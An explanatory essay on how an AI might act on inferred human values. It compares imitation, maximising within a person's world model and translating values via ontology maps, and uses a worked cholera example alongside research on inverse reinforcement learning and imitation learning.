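# How an AI should act on inferred human values: imitation, utility optimisation and translation between world models

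## What the AI has inferred, and three ways to act on it

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that learn what people value, so that programmers don't have to specify it all in advance. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, describes such a system as one that learns human values and then tries to act according to them. Researchers mostly try to infer these values from behaviour. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that people care about much more than their actions can show, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample. He argues that a person's values have a rational structure, which would let an AI infer some of them from others. Sotala identifies a more basic problem, the lack of a satisfactory definition of human values.

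Even if an AI learned perfectly what a person wants, how they picture the world and how they tend to behave, it would still need a rule for choosing its own actions.

Suppose a woman wants her fern to live but thinks drooping leaves always mean thirst. She waters it every day except at weekends, when she tends to forget, and the overwatering is killing it. An AI that copies her will water the fern on weekdays and skip most weekends. An AI that looks for the best plan given her beliefs will water it every day and kill it sooner. A third AI might combine her goal with its own knowledge of roots and let the pot dry out, which is presumably what she would have asked for had she known more. To do this, the third AI has to decide what counts as the fern "living" in its own model of plants, and such a decision is easy for ferns but not for happiness or freedom.

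### Taylor's value-learning sovereign

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, compared these options in a post titled "A sketch of a value-learning sovereign". GreaterWrong (2015), a mirror of the forum LessWrong, lists the post under 20 December 2015. In the terminology of the time, a "sovereign" is an agent that infers human values and then optimises for them in expectation, pausing to learn more about them when the information is worth the delay. The usual contrast is with a "genie", an AI that carries out a fairly concrete physical task, such as producing food, while disturbing the rest of the world as little as possible and shutting down when people tell it to.

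Taylor did not recommend building a sovereign. An agent that learns the wrong values and optimises for them without restraint could do catastrophic damage, and she thought, as did everyone she had talked to at MIRI, that the design was probably too error-prone for the first advanced general AI. She also said that her concrete models were almost certainly wrong, even assuming somebody had to build a sovereign, but she offered them as the best illustration of value learning she could write down at the time. They are useful because they are specific enough for a reader to see where each one fails.

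### World models, policies and expected utility

A common way to represent what someone values is a utility function, which assigns a number to each way the world might go. In Taylor's version, a utility function U assigns each entire history of the world, ω, a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for better histories. The set of all histories is Ω.

Writing down U requires Ω, which depends on who is describing the world. A chemist and a cook can describe the same kitchen using different objects and laws. An agent's *ontology*, or world model, is the set of states, objects and laws it uses to describe the world.

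Taylor makes this precise with a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent acting step by step in a world that it cannot fully see. At each step the agent takes an action, the state of the world changes (possibly at random), and the agent receives an observation of the new state. An ontology then consists of

- a set S of states the world can be in;
- a probability distribution over the state in which it starts;
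- a law giving the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action;
- a law giving the probability of each observation, given the state.

"Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the present state. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives observations but never sees the state itself. The person and the AI have the same possible actions and observations, but their models of the world may have different states and laws.

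Her illustration is a vacuum cleaner that moves between squares of floor. The state records where the machine is and which squares are dirty. The actions include sucking up dirt and moving right, and the observation is "clean" or "dirty" for the square under the machine. One suitable utility function is discounted cleanliness:

U(ω) = (1 − γ) × (c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …)

Here cₜ is the share of squares that are clean at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. With γ = 0.9, a clean floor ten steps from now has about 35% of the weight of a clean floor now. The discounting keeps the sum finite, so the same function can score a history that never ends.

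A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of actions and observations. It amounts to an infinite decision tree with a branch for everything the agent might observe. A policy and a world model together assign a probability to every history ω of the world. The policy's *expected utility*, E[U(ω) | π], is the sum of the utilities of these histories, each weighted by its probability. Since the probabilities depend on the world model, the same policy can have a high expected utility in one model and a low one in another, which causes most of the difficulty in acting on someone else's values.

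Taylor flags two simplifications in her framework. The first is that the agent is "Cartesian", meaning that it sits outside its environment and nothing in the world can alter its thinking, though it still takes actions and receives observations. The same is true of AIXI, a theoretical agent that *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes as exchanging actions for observations and rewards with an environment, holding a probability distribution over all computable environments, and choosing actions with high expected reward under that distribution. Taylor's agent differs from AIXI in maximising a utility over world histories rather than a reward signal. The second simplification is that states have only one level of description. People think of a dog as a dog but can also think of it as a collection of cells, and Taylor expected both human and AI concepts to have some such layering.

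### What the AI knows about the person

The AI infers the *human model*, Ω_H, and the *human utility function*, U_H, from the person's actions and observations. Ω_H is the person's picture of how the world works, and U_H scores histories as Ω_H describes them. The AI also has its own model, Ω_AI, which is usually more accurate than Ω_H.

The AI needs to infer a separate Ω_H because people act on preferences about the world as they picture it. Taylor observed that the value-learning algorithms of her day looked for a utility function directly over Ω_AI, as if a person's values were about the world as the AI describes it. Among them was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would explain a person's behaviour. She rejected this approach as bad psychology. Suppose someone gets a calculation wrong because she does not know about quantum physics, but the AI does. If the AI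 cannot represent her ignorance, it can explain her action in two ways. It can conclude that she wanted the result the mistake produced, and so learn the wrong values. Or it can attribute the action to error. But her errors will follow a pattern, since they all come from the same false picture, and to predict that pattern the AI has to describe the picture, which requires Ω_H.

The *behaviour model* predicts a person's actions from their model, their values and their habits of error. It is a policy, π_H, that depends on Ω_H and U_H. Economists often assume that people maximise expected utility, which would make π_H the best policy given the person's own model and values. Taylor thought this unrealistic and wanted a behaviour model that allows for bad choices. Cognitive science could help build one. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues,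 2026) reports that decision tree search has become the main computational framework for modelling how people plan. In this framework, a planner imagines an action, simulates what would follow, imagines a further action, and so on for several steps. Such a model can include ordinary human failings, such as stopping the search too early or missing a branch because it never came to mind.

Different combinations of beliefs, values and errors can produce the same behaviour, so inferring the right one is a serious problem in itself. For now, we assume that the AI has done it.

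### The three rules

The first rule is *imitation*. After a history h of actions and observations, the AI draws its next action from the distribution that the behaviour model gives for the person:

a ~ π_H(h)

An AI that imitates a person does what the person would do, with the same frequencies, including mistakes. It keeps the person's limits in planning and prediction, so it overlooks the good options the person overlooks and acts as though it held the person's false beliefs. The advantage of imitation is that it requires only accurate predictions of behaviour. The AI does not need to separate those predictions cleanly into beliefs, values and errors.

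The second rule is *maximising in the human model*. The AI searches all policies for the one with the highest expected U_H, and computes the expectation with the person's own model of the world:

π₂ = argmax over π of E[U_H(ω) | π], with ω distributed according to Ω_H

Once the AI has used the behaviour model to infer Ω_H and U_H, it discards that model, and with it the person's slips and oversights. Taylor illustrates the benefit with Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that make a long logical formula true. Finding such values can take an enormous search, but checking them is quick. A person who could never find the solution already has a world model that correctly predicts it will work, so the AI can find it for them without knowing anything about the world that they do not. The AI is still limited by the person's predictions. Where Ω_H is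 wrong about what an action will cause, the AI plans around the wrong consequence, and searches much more thoroughly than the person could.

The third rule is *translation*. The AI carries the person's utility function over to its own model and maximises there:

π₃ = argmax over π of E[U_AI(ω) | π], with ω distributed according to Ω_AI

The difficulty is in getting U_AI, because U_H is defined only on histories as the person would describe them. Taylor's device is an *ontology map*, φ, which sends each state of the AI model to a probability distribution over states of the human model. The distribution says which of the person's descriptions best fits the situation, and how well. (She wrote the map for whole histories, but remarked that mapping states is more intuitive and that the choice should not matter much.) The translated utility is then the average of the person's utility over those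 descriptions:

U_AI(ω) = E[U_H(φ(ω))]

Translation aims to avoid both limits. The AI plans with its own search and predicts with its own knowledge, and takes only the values from the person. Whether this works depends on the map φ, which can be computed in many ways that give different answers. If φ is wrong, a capable AI will use accurate predictions to pursue the wrong thing. Taylor concluded that the map would have to be very powerful and very reliable, and was "quite pessimistic" about getting one.

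She did not think much of imitation by itself either, and expected it to be more useful as part of other designs, such as approval-directed agents, which take whichever action they predict an overseer would rate highest. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disagreed in a comment on the post. He accepted that the first two rules work well only if the person can come to model the world as well as the AI does, and that imitation also requires the person to plan as well as the AI. But he argued that if people could reach that level of understanding, they could probably learn to plan equally well, and then imitation would be enough. He was much more optimistic about this route than about translating the person's values while the gap in understanding remained.

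### The cholera example

We can compare the rules by arithmetic using a small case with invented numbers. Cholera has broken out in a town whose council believes that foul air causes the disease. The AI knows that the cause is contaminated water. The council could burn tar in the streets, flush the town's cesspools into the river, close a public pump, or do nothing. The AI has to choose one of these four actions on the council's behalf.

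The council wants few deaths and dislikes foul air. Its utility function is

U_H = −(deaths per thousand inhabitants) − 40 if the air is foul

| Action | Deaths per thousand, human model | Air, human model | Deaths per thousand, AI model | How often the council does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn tar | 20 | clear | 30 | 80% |
| Flush cesspools into the river | 5 | clear | 60 | never; it has not thought of it |
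| Close the pump | 30 | foul | 4 | never |
| Do nothing | 30 | foul | 30 | 20% |

The second and third columns show Ω_H, the council's model, in which tar smoke drives out some of the bad air and flushing the cesspools works better because it removes the stench at its source. Closing a pump doesn't affect the air, so the council expects as many deaths as if it did nothing. The fourth column shows Ω_AI, in which smoke has no effect on the water, the pump draws up most of the infection, and flushing sends sewage into a river from which people drink. The two models give the same death toll only if nobody does anything. In this example, the AI's figures are true by stipulation.

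The last column is the behaviour model. Two of its entries are zero, for different reasons. Because of a false belief, the council sees no reason to close the pump. It has never considered flushing the cesspools in its planning, although by its own beliefs it has an excellent reason to, and it would see the point at once if somebody suggested it.

The example leaves out a good deal. It treats the council as a single person with one set of beliefs, though no real council is like that. It covers one decision with certain outcomes, so a policy is just a choice among four actions, or a set of probabilities for them, and a history is a single result. It also leaves out learning, whereas a council that kept records would eventually notice that burning tar leaves the death toll at 30. The utilities are negative, while Taylor's lie between 0 and 1, but adding 100 and dividing by 100 puts every combination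 of deaths and air in the table within her range without changing the ranking of the actions.

The 40-point penalty for foul air is added to the penalty for deaths, so the council considers foul air itself as bad as forty deaths per thousand, apart from any disease it expects the air to cause. We can't tell from U_H whether the council would still mind foul air as much if it learned that air does not carry cholera, because U_H only scores the world as the council now describes it. Taylor made the general point that a utility function tied to a person's present model cannot express truly terminal goals, the things they would want for their own sake after thinking their concepts through.

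The table also has no air column for the AI's model, because that model has no variable called "foul air". It contains gases in various concentrations, bacteria in the water and people who notice smells, and φ determines which of its states count as foul air. Suppose that, for a fifth measure not in the table, the AI predicts 10 deaths per thousand and a faint smell of hydrogen sulphide. Suppose also that φ maps this state to "10 deaths, foul air" with probability 0.7 and to "10 deaths, clear air" with probability 0.3. The council's utility is −50 for the first description and −10 for the second, so U_AI = 0.7 × (−50) + 0.3 × (−10) = −38. If φ instead mapped the state to clear air with certainty, U_AI would be −10. The AI's forecast is the same in both cases, so the 28-point difference comes entirely from φ.

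## Separating a person's values from their beliefs and mistakes

To maximise utility in the human model, or to translate from that model, the AI needs the person's utility function U_H and world model Ω_H. It can't observe either, so it has to infer both from what the person does, using the behaviour model. Imitation can skip this inference, but the other two rules depend on it completely. If the AI mistakes a false belief for a desire, better planning will produce more of something the person never wanted.

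More data about a person's behaviour would not be enough to separate their values from their beliefs and mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the question stays open even for an AI that already knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as two parts. A reward function R scores each action in each situation, and a *planner* p turns any reward function into a policy. The planner covers everything between wanting and acting, including skill, bias, forgetfulness and false belief, so it would include the council's theory of foul air. The AI has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) equals the person's observed policy, π_H.

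Suppose, to keep things simple, that the council burns tar every time. Some explanations of this are very easy to construct:

- Full rationality: burning tar has a reward of 1, everything else has 0, and the council takes the action with the highest reward.
- Full anti-rationality: burning tar has a reward of −1, everything else has 0, and the council takes the action with the lowest reward.
- Indifference: every action has a reward of 0, and the council burns tar regardless.

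A more troubling explanation reverses both the planner p and the reward R in the correct pair, in which the council wants few deaths. If the reversed planner −p is defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R), then (−p)(−R) = p(R), which is the same policy as before. Under this explanation, the council wants as many deaths as possible but is so consistently mistaken that it acts exactly like a council that wants few.

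Every reward function fits every policy, because there is always a planner that outputs that policy whatever the reward. Observing behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the AI follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst loss possible under any policy and any reward function.

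Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit equally well, doesn't rule out the wrong ones here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Given any planner and reward that fit, a short program can run the planner on the reward and recover the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a program that has the policy can build the rational, anti-rational and indifferent explanations in a few more lines, which makes them about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing the correct pair takes little more than two minus signs, so the explanation in which the council wants deaths is about as simple as the one in which it doesn't.

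The correct pair is probably more complex than the three easy ones, because it has to record how far each action falls short of what the person wanted, and human bias is irregular. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes what people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, so any verdict contains information that the behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the correct pair is more complex, and their arguments for this are mostly qualitative. They prove the earlier steps, but the proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, since somebody could design one in which the correct pair is one character long. Simplicity still doesn't identify the correct pair when a program's running time counts as well as its length.

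All these pairs predict the council's behaviour equally well, so they lead to different results only when the AI acts on them. If it acted on the reversed pair, it would count the 60 deaths per thousand from flushing the cesspools as a reason to flush them.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the AI needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational. Nobody can deduce these assumptions from observation. People must already share some of them, since they judge each other's motives all the time and often agree.

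One possible assumption is that how a person reaches a decision is evidence of what they want. In an example from the same paper, Alice holds a very strong poker hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting as if he holds that pair. She calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, take his confidence as a sign that he will win, and hope to flatter him by losing. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. An observer could tell them apart if they could see inside Alice's head whether she was estimating the odds or judging Bob's confidence. But the observer would still need to know which of her thoughts were about cards, and labelling the contents of a brain is itself a hard problem.

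### The shortcut in inverse reinforcement learning

Most practical methods avoid the problem by fixing the planner in advance. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to maximise a reward that somebody has specified. This works for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but it is hard to write down a reward for scrambling an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, infers the reward from a demonstration instead. The usual behaviour model makes better actions exponentially more likely:

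P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

With β = 0 the person acts at random, and with a very large β they nearly always choose the best action. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists arrived at the same formula independently. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million trips on Google Maps to fit a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

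To compute the value of an action, the method must predict its consequences, normally using the true laws of the environment or the best estimate of them. In the notation of the cholera example, it assumes Ω_H = Ω_AI. This is probably close enough for drivers, who mostly know what the roads are like, but it goes badly wrong for the council.

By the AI's own figures, burning tar and doing nothing both lead to 30 deaths per thousand, but the council burns tar four times as often. With β = 1, the formula can reproduce this only if burning tar is worth ln 4, or about 1.4 points, more than doing nothing. Deaths can't account for the difference, so the AI concludes that the council likes smoke. Its inference about the pump is worse. Closing the pump would prevent 26 deaths per thousand, but the council never does so. The AI must conclude either that the council hardly cares about deaths or that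 it objects to closed pumps strongly enough to more than outweigh those 26 deaths.

The AI could instead attribute the behaviour to error by lowering β, but random error doesn't fit behaviour this regular. As β falls towards zero, the formula spreads the council's choices evenly over all four actions, two of which the council never takes. This is why Taylor wanted the AI to infer a separate Ω_H.

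Under the council's own beliefs, burning tar scores −20 and doing nothing scores −70, so its preference for tar makes sense without assuming that it likes smoke. An AI that understood this could also predict that the council would buy large fans if somebody offered them. But under the formula, flushing the cesspools should be the most common choice, at −5, and the council has never thought of it. Unless the behaviour model includes which options come to mind, the AI will wrongly infer that the council dislikes flushing.

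*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews the theory on how errors in the behaviour model affect the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong behaviour model almost always leads to wrong reward functions. Hong and colleagues found that where actions vary continuously, as in steering a car, an arbitrarily small error in the behaviour model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

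### Models with room for false beliefs

The obvious remedy is to model how people go wrong and infer their errors along with their values. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for a person walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch. The person may have false beliefs about which restaurants are open. They may also discount the future hyperbolically, which makes their preferences inconsistent over time. For example, if a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its value, the person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to them today. But they prefer $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44 today) to $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23). When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

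Only some people foresee such reversals. A "naive" walker sets out for the vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A "sophisticated" walker with the same tastes takes a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop. But the longer route also passes a noodle shop, so the walker may instead have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed.

Evans and colleagues describe each possible walker by beliefs, utilities, a discount rate, a noise level and a type (consistent, naive or sophisticated). They use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each combination given the route. In one test, the walker chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, treating the doughnuts as lapses. A version that allowed only consistent preferences inferred a taste for doughnuts and could explain the café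 visit only as noise. Of 50 people shown the same three walks, 54% thought the walker preferred the café.

That 54% has a margin of error of 7 points, so it is hard to distinguish from an even split. It also measures agreement with human judges, who share the assumptions that the researchers built in, and Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority. The study does establish that a model can recover the ordinary human explanations for odd behaviour, including mistaken beliefs, when researchers have first built those kinds of explanation into it.

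Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, avoid much of the ambiguity by learning a person's beliefs first, on tasks where the goal is already known. They assume that the person acts nearly optimally given their own idea of how the controls work. If the AI knows where a player is trying to go, the player's button presses show what they think the buttons do. A single task isn't enough, because the same presses could come from a player who believed that every button led straight to that one target. Using several targets rules this out, since the same beliefs have to explain the player's choices for every target.

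In a simulated grid of 49 squares, the researchers scrambled the controls so that "left" might mean "down". Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the simulated user knew the real controls, failed to recover the user's goals. It succeeded when the researchers first inferred the user's mistaken beliefs about the controls and gave those to the algorithm. A method that estimated beliefs and goals together from the same behaviour did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. This is roughly what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, which Reddy and colleagues cite as support.

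They then tried the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between players. The algorithm inferred that players acted as though the game ran more slowly than it did. When a player pressed a button, the assistant worked out what the player expected to happen and fired the thruster that would come closest to producing that result under the real physics.

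Assisted players landed successfully more often and crashed less often, and both differences were large compared with the variation between players (F(1,11) = 109.58 and 126.33, with p < 0.0001 for each). They made 84 actions a minute, compared with 18 without help. When asked whether the game had carried out their intended actions, they answered 5.25 on average on a seven-point scale, up from 2.75. But the assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, and slowing down a fast game might help any player. The landings are therefore better evidence that the assistant was useful than that it correctly inferred what the players were thinking.

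The assistant carries out the player's intention using a better model of the world, which is translation on a small scale. This case is easy because the player's and the assistant's models both describe the craft by its positions and speeds, and differ only in how these change. The council's model, by contrast, contains foul air, which the AI's model does not. The beliefs that Reddy and colleagues inferred were also simple, with at most seven parameters in the continuous tasks. Their method needs training tasks with known goals, and they report that learning the beliefs without known goals is possible in principle but usually too difficult.

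### Recent attempts

If people's errors are too varied to describe one by one, an AI might learn them from examples. Schwarzer and colleagues train a neural network on behaviour from many tasks, each paired with the reward the person was pursuing. One part of the network compresses the behaviour into a short summary of the task, and another uses that summary to predict the reward in a new situation. The method needs no theory of human error and can use gestures as well as failed attempts. It came close to the highest possible score on an existing benchmark for flawed behaviour, and did well on simulated robot-arm tasks such as picking up and placing an object. The researchers prove that, given enough data, the method makes the best inferences the behaviour allows.

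That proof requires the behaviour in use to come from the same distribution as the behaviour in training. The training data also needs correct labels. Researchers can supply these when they set the task themselves, but nobody can give the AI data on councils labelled with their true utility functions.

Another difficulty is that people are often still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI that watches somebody learn by experience, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. Suppose first that the AI knows only that the viewer's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero over time. It can then learn which choice is best by assuming that the latest choice is the right one. But no algorithm can reliably learn the rest of the viewer's preferences from this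 knowledge alone. Once the viewer watches only thrillers, the AI can't tell whether comedies were a close second or a distant last, which it would need to know if no thrillers were left.

The result is better if the viewer keeps choosing with the exponential formula as her estimates improve. She then still makes the small mistake of returning to comedies now and again, and the AI can infer from the frequency how much she likes them, provided it knows what kind of mistake this is. If the AI knows β, simple averages of her choices are enough to bound its error.

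People's beliefs about the AI itself can distort the data too. Chatbot developers commonly ask people to compare answers or actions, then train the system to produce what people prefer. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) shows, in theory and in synthetic experiments, that this can make the system behave worse if those people are wrong about what it can do. Someone who thinks a robot is clumsy may prefer it to take the long way round a table of glasses, and the robot may learn that people like detours. In a study with human participants, changing what they expected of an agent also changed the preferences they reported.

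An AI that knows a person's beliefs exactly may still be unable to infer their values. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) explains why, using the case of a person who sees only part of what happened and gives feedback on what they believe happened. The paper calls a belief model "complete" if any change to the person's values that would leave all their feedback the same would also leave their true evaluation of every outcome the same. Many belief models are not complete. For example, a council might assume that the air was foul whenever it hears of many deaths, and clear whenever it hears of few. Its ratings of such reports would show how much it dislikes deaths and foul air together, but not how much it dislikes each. The 40 points for foul air could instead be 10 or 60, and even an AI that understood the council's theory of disease perfectly could not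 tell which was right.

### Whether there is a utility function to find

In the forum post *The AI is the model*, Charlie Steiner rejects the assumption made so far that the council has a true utility function, however hard it is to identify. He argues that a description of a person in terms of atoms contains no desires. "Charlie wants to go to the gym" makes sense only at a level of description that includes people, gyms and going. No such level is uniquely correct, so no utility function is either. He also objects on practical grounds that people care about how things unfold over time, so a utility function in the AI's terms would have to score whole histories of the world and would be far too large to write out. The AI would have to keep consulting its model of the person as it planned, and so would work out values and plans together instead of passing a finished U_H to a separate planning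 step.

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) reach a related conclusion from philosophy and decision theory in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that preferences leave out much of the meaning of human values, and that some values may be incommensurable, with no common scale on which to weigh them. The cholera example assumes such a scale when it equates foul air with forty deaths per thousand. If the council has never settled on an exchange rate, there is no true figure for better inference to find. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have AI systems follow standards that suit the systems' social roles and are negotiated by the people affected.

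Paul Christiano had expressed a similar doubt in the comments on Taylor's post. Taylor wrote there that she saw few promising ways to directly attack the problem of inferring goals from behaviour, and that she now leaned towards looking for methods that avoid identifying ontologies. Christiano agreed that the prospects were poor. He thought the problem was probably "ill-posed" even without any difference in world models, and that it was better to avoid approaches that depended on solving it.

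One answer is to let people decide how an AI should interpret them. *New year, new research agenda post* proposes finding a way of modelling humans that includes their preferences about how they want to be modelled. A smoker who wants to quit could then tell the AI to treat each cigarette as a lapse. This makes the choice of level less arbitrary, but somebody still has to choose the starting point, because the AI needs some way of interpreting people before it can learn how they want to be interpreted. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own values shift with things as slight as the order of the questions.

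A better reply is that the AI needs to know only enough about a person's utility function to rank the plans it can choose between, and many different interpretations of the person's values may give the same ranking. Suppose that closing the pump leaves the air foul, while flushing the cesspools or burning tar clears it. By the AI's death figures, closing the pump still beats flushing for any foul-air penalty below 56 points, so the AI can reject flushing without knowing the exact penalty, and it can plan with several candidate utility functions at once. Those functions may rank closing the pump and burning tar differently, though, because closing the pump is better only if the penalty is below 26 points. It is hard to imagine a council accepting 26 extra deaths per thousand to be rid of a smell, but that judgement comes from knowing what people are like, not from the council's behaviour alone.

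## Copying what the person would do

An AI can copy what a person would do without inferring that person's values. It records what the person does in many situations, trains a model to predict the next action from the history, and acts by sampling from the model's predictions. This is *behavioural cloning*, which dates back to 1964 (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, 2019). The first stage of training a language model works in much the same way, with human writing as the demonstrations and the next word as the action.

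In a common version, the AI has n recorded pairs, each consisting of a history hᵢ and the action aᵢ that the person took after it. The AI chooses the policy π that minimises the logarithmic loss:

−(log π(a₁ | h₁) + log π(a₂ | h₂) + … + log π(aₙ | hₙ))

The loss is small when π gives high probabilities to the actions the person took. It doesn't depend on the results of those actions, so the AI can minimise it without knowing what the person was trying to achieve or whether they succeeded.

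The cholera example has only one situation, so the policy with the lowest loss reproduces the council's frequencies. The AI burns tar with probability 0.8 and does nothing with probability 0.2. The council would expect 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 22 deaths per thousand. By the AI's figures, 30 people per thousand die whichever action it takes. The AI knows that closing the pump would reduce this to 4, but imitation gives it no way to use that knowledge.

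More data would not prevent any deaths. The standard error of the AI's estimate of the 80% would fall from 4 percentage points with 100 recorded decisions to 0.4 with 10,000, but 30 people would die either way. The AI could also remove the council's inconsistency by always taking the most likely action, which is burning tar. By the council's own beliefs, burning tar scores −20 and doing nothing, which also leaves the air foul, scores −70. Always burning tar would therefore raise the average score from −30 to −20, but it wouldn't save anybody.

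On the other hand, the AI never flushes the cesspools, which would kill 60 per thousand, but only because the council hasn't thought of it. If someone suggested flushing them to the council, an AI trained on the council's later decisions would probably start doing it too.

All this assumes a perfect copy, which may be hard to make. In a comment on *A sketch of a value learning sovereign*, Christiano suggested that imitating someone's behaviour effectively may be harder than solving the same task in a very different way.

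### How small errors grow

Behavioural cloning trains an AI on situations that a person got into, but once the AI is acting, its own actions affect which situations it faces. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings of their driving contain few views from the edge. If an AI trained on these recordings drifts a little, it sees something unlike its training data, steers worse, and drifts further.

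Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total cost of following the policy π. Let ε be the probability that the copy chooses a different action from the person, averaged over the situations that the person encounters. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π_H) + T²ε

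With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the copy averages 0.1 mistakes per run on the person's own path. If each mistake added one unit of cost and had no further effect, copying would raise the total cost by 0.1. The bound allows an increase of up to 10, a hundred times as much.

This can happen. Suppose the copy goes wrong 10% of the time at the first step but would match the person perfectly at the other 99 steps if it stayed on the person's path. Its average error rate is only 0.001. But if a wrong first step takes it off that path for the whole run, with a penalty of 1 per step, the expected extra penalty is 0.1 × 100 = 10.

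If the errors are spread evenly, the expected loss is about half as large. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short argument for this. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and a copy that never recovers then loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Summing over 100 steps gives an expected loss of about 4.9.

The total cost cannot exceed T, so the bound is useful only when ε is below 1/T. If a copy chooses the right action 99% of the time over 100 steps, the bound does not rule out the maximum cost of 100.

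### Asking the person about the copy's mistakes

One remedy is to let the copy make its mistakes and ask the person what they would do next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It begins with ordinary behavioural cloning. The copy then attempts the task, and the person labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. DAgger adds these labels to all the earlier data, trains a new copy on all of it, and repeats. At the end, it keeps the copy that does best on a validation test.

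One test of DAgger used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, with a track that floats in space so that a badly steered kart falls off. A human player demonstrated the steering. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the player's laps were much alike and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, the copy never fell off.

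In a second test, the copy learned to play Super Mario Bros. from a planning program that could simulate the game exactly. The program always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the data contained no examples of getting out after coming right up against one. A cloned Mario that ended up there often stayed stuck. DAgger copies eventually ran into the same obstacles during training and learned to get past them. The best version travelled about 3,030 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

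The improvement in theory depends on how easily the person can recover from the copy's mistakes. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the person takes over immediately afterwards. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, DAgger finds a policy with

J(π) ≤ J(π_H) + uTε_N + a constant

Here ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy on the situations collected over all N rounds. If u is 2, ε_N is 0.001 and T is 100, the middle term is 0.2. A kart near the edge of the track can steer back, so u is small. If a wrong action ruins the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the middle term again grows with the square of T. This is why *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* finds that DAgger cannot improve on cloning in the worst case, even though it can ask the person questions.

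Even plain cloning does not always get worse as tasks get longer. The T² bound assumes a given error rate ε and doesn't cover how many demonstrations the AI needs to reach it. Longer demonstrations contain more examples, which helps if the AI is learning one policy that applies at every step. Suppose the AI minimises the logarithmic loss, its set of candidate policies includes the person's and doesn't grow with T, and the total penalty for a run stays within fixed limits however long the run is. Then the number of demonstrations it needs can be independent of T. If every step can add a full unit of penalty, the shortfall grows in proportion to T, which is still much better than T². Experiments support this, and in Atari games the shortfall fell slightly as the runs got longer.

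All these results compare the copy with the person. If the council's policy leads to 30 deaths per thousand people, those deaths are already counted in J(π_H), and a copy that adds no more counts as a complete success. DAgger has the same limitation. The AI could ask the council what it would do in a town that had run out of tar, and the answer would make the copy more accurate, but the council would still base that answer on its beliefs about the air.

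### Copying the wrong cause

A copy can also predict a person's actions very well for the wrong reasons. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model trained on pictures that include the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recorded driver almost perfectly, but once the model is driving, the light stays off until it brakes, and it doesn't brake until the light comes on. A model trained on pictures without the dashboard has less information but drives better, because it has to learn to brake for a pedestrian in the road instead.

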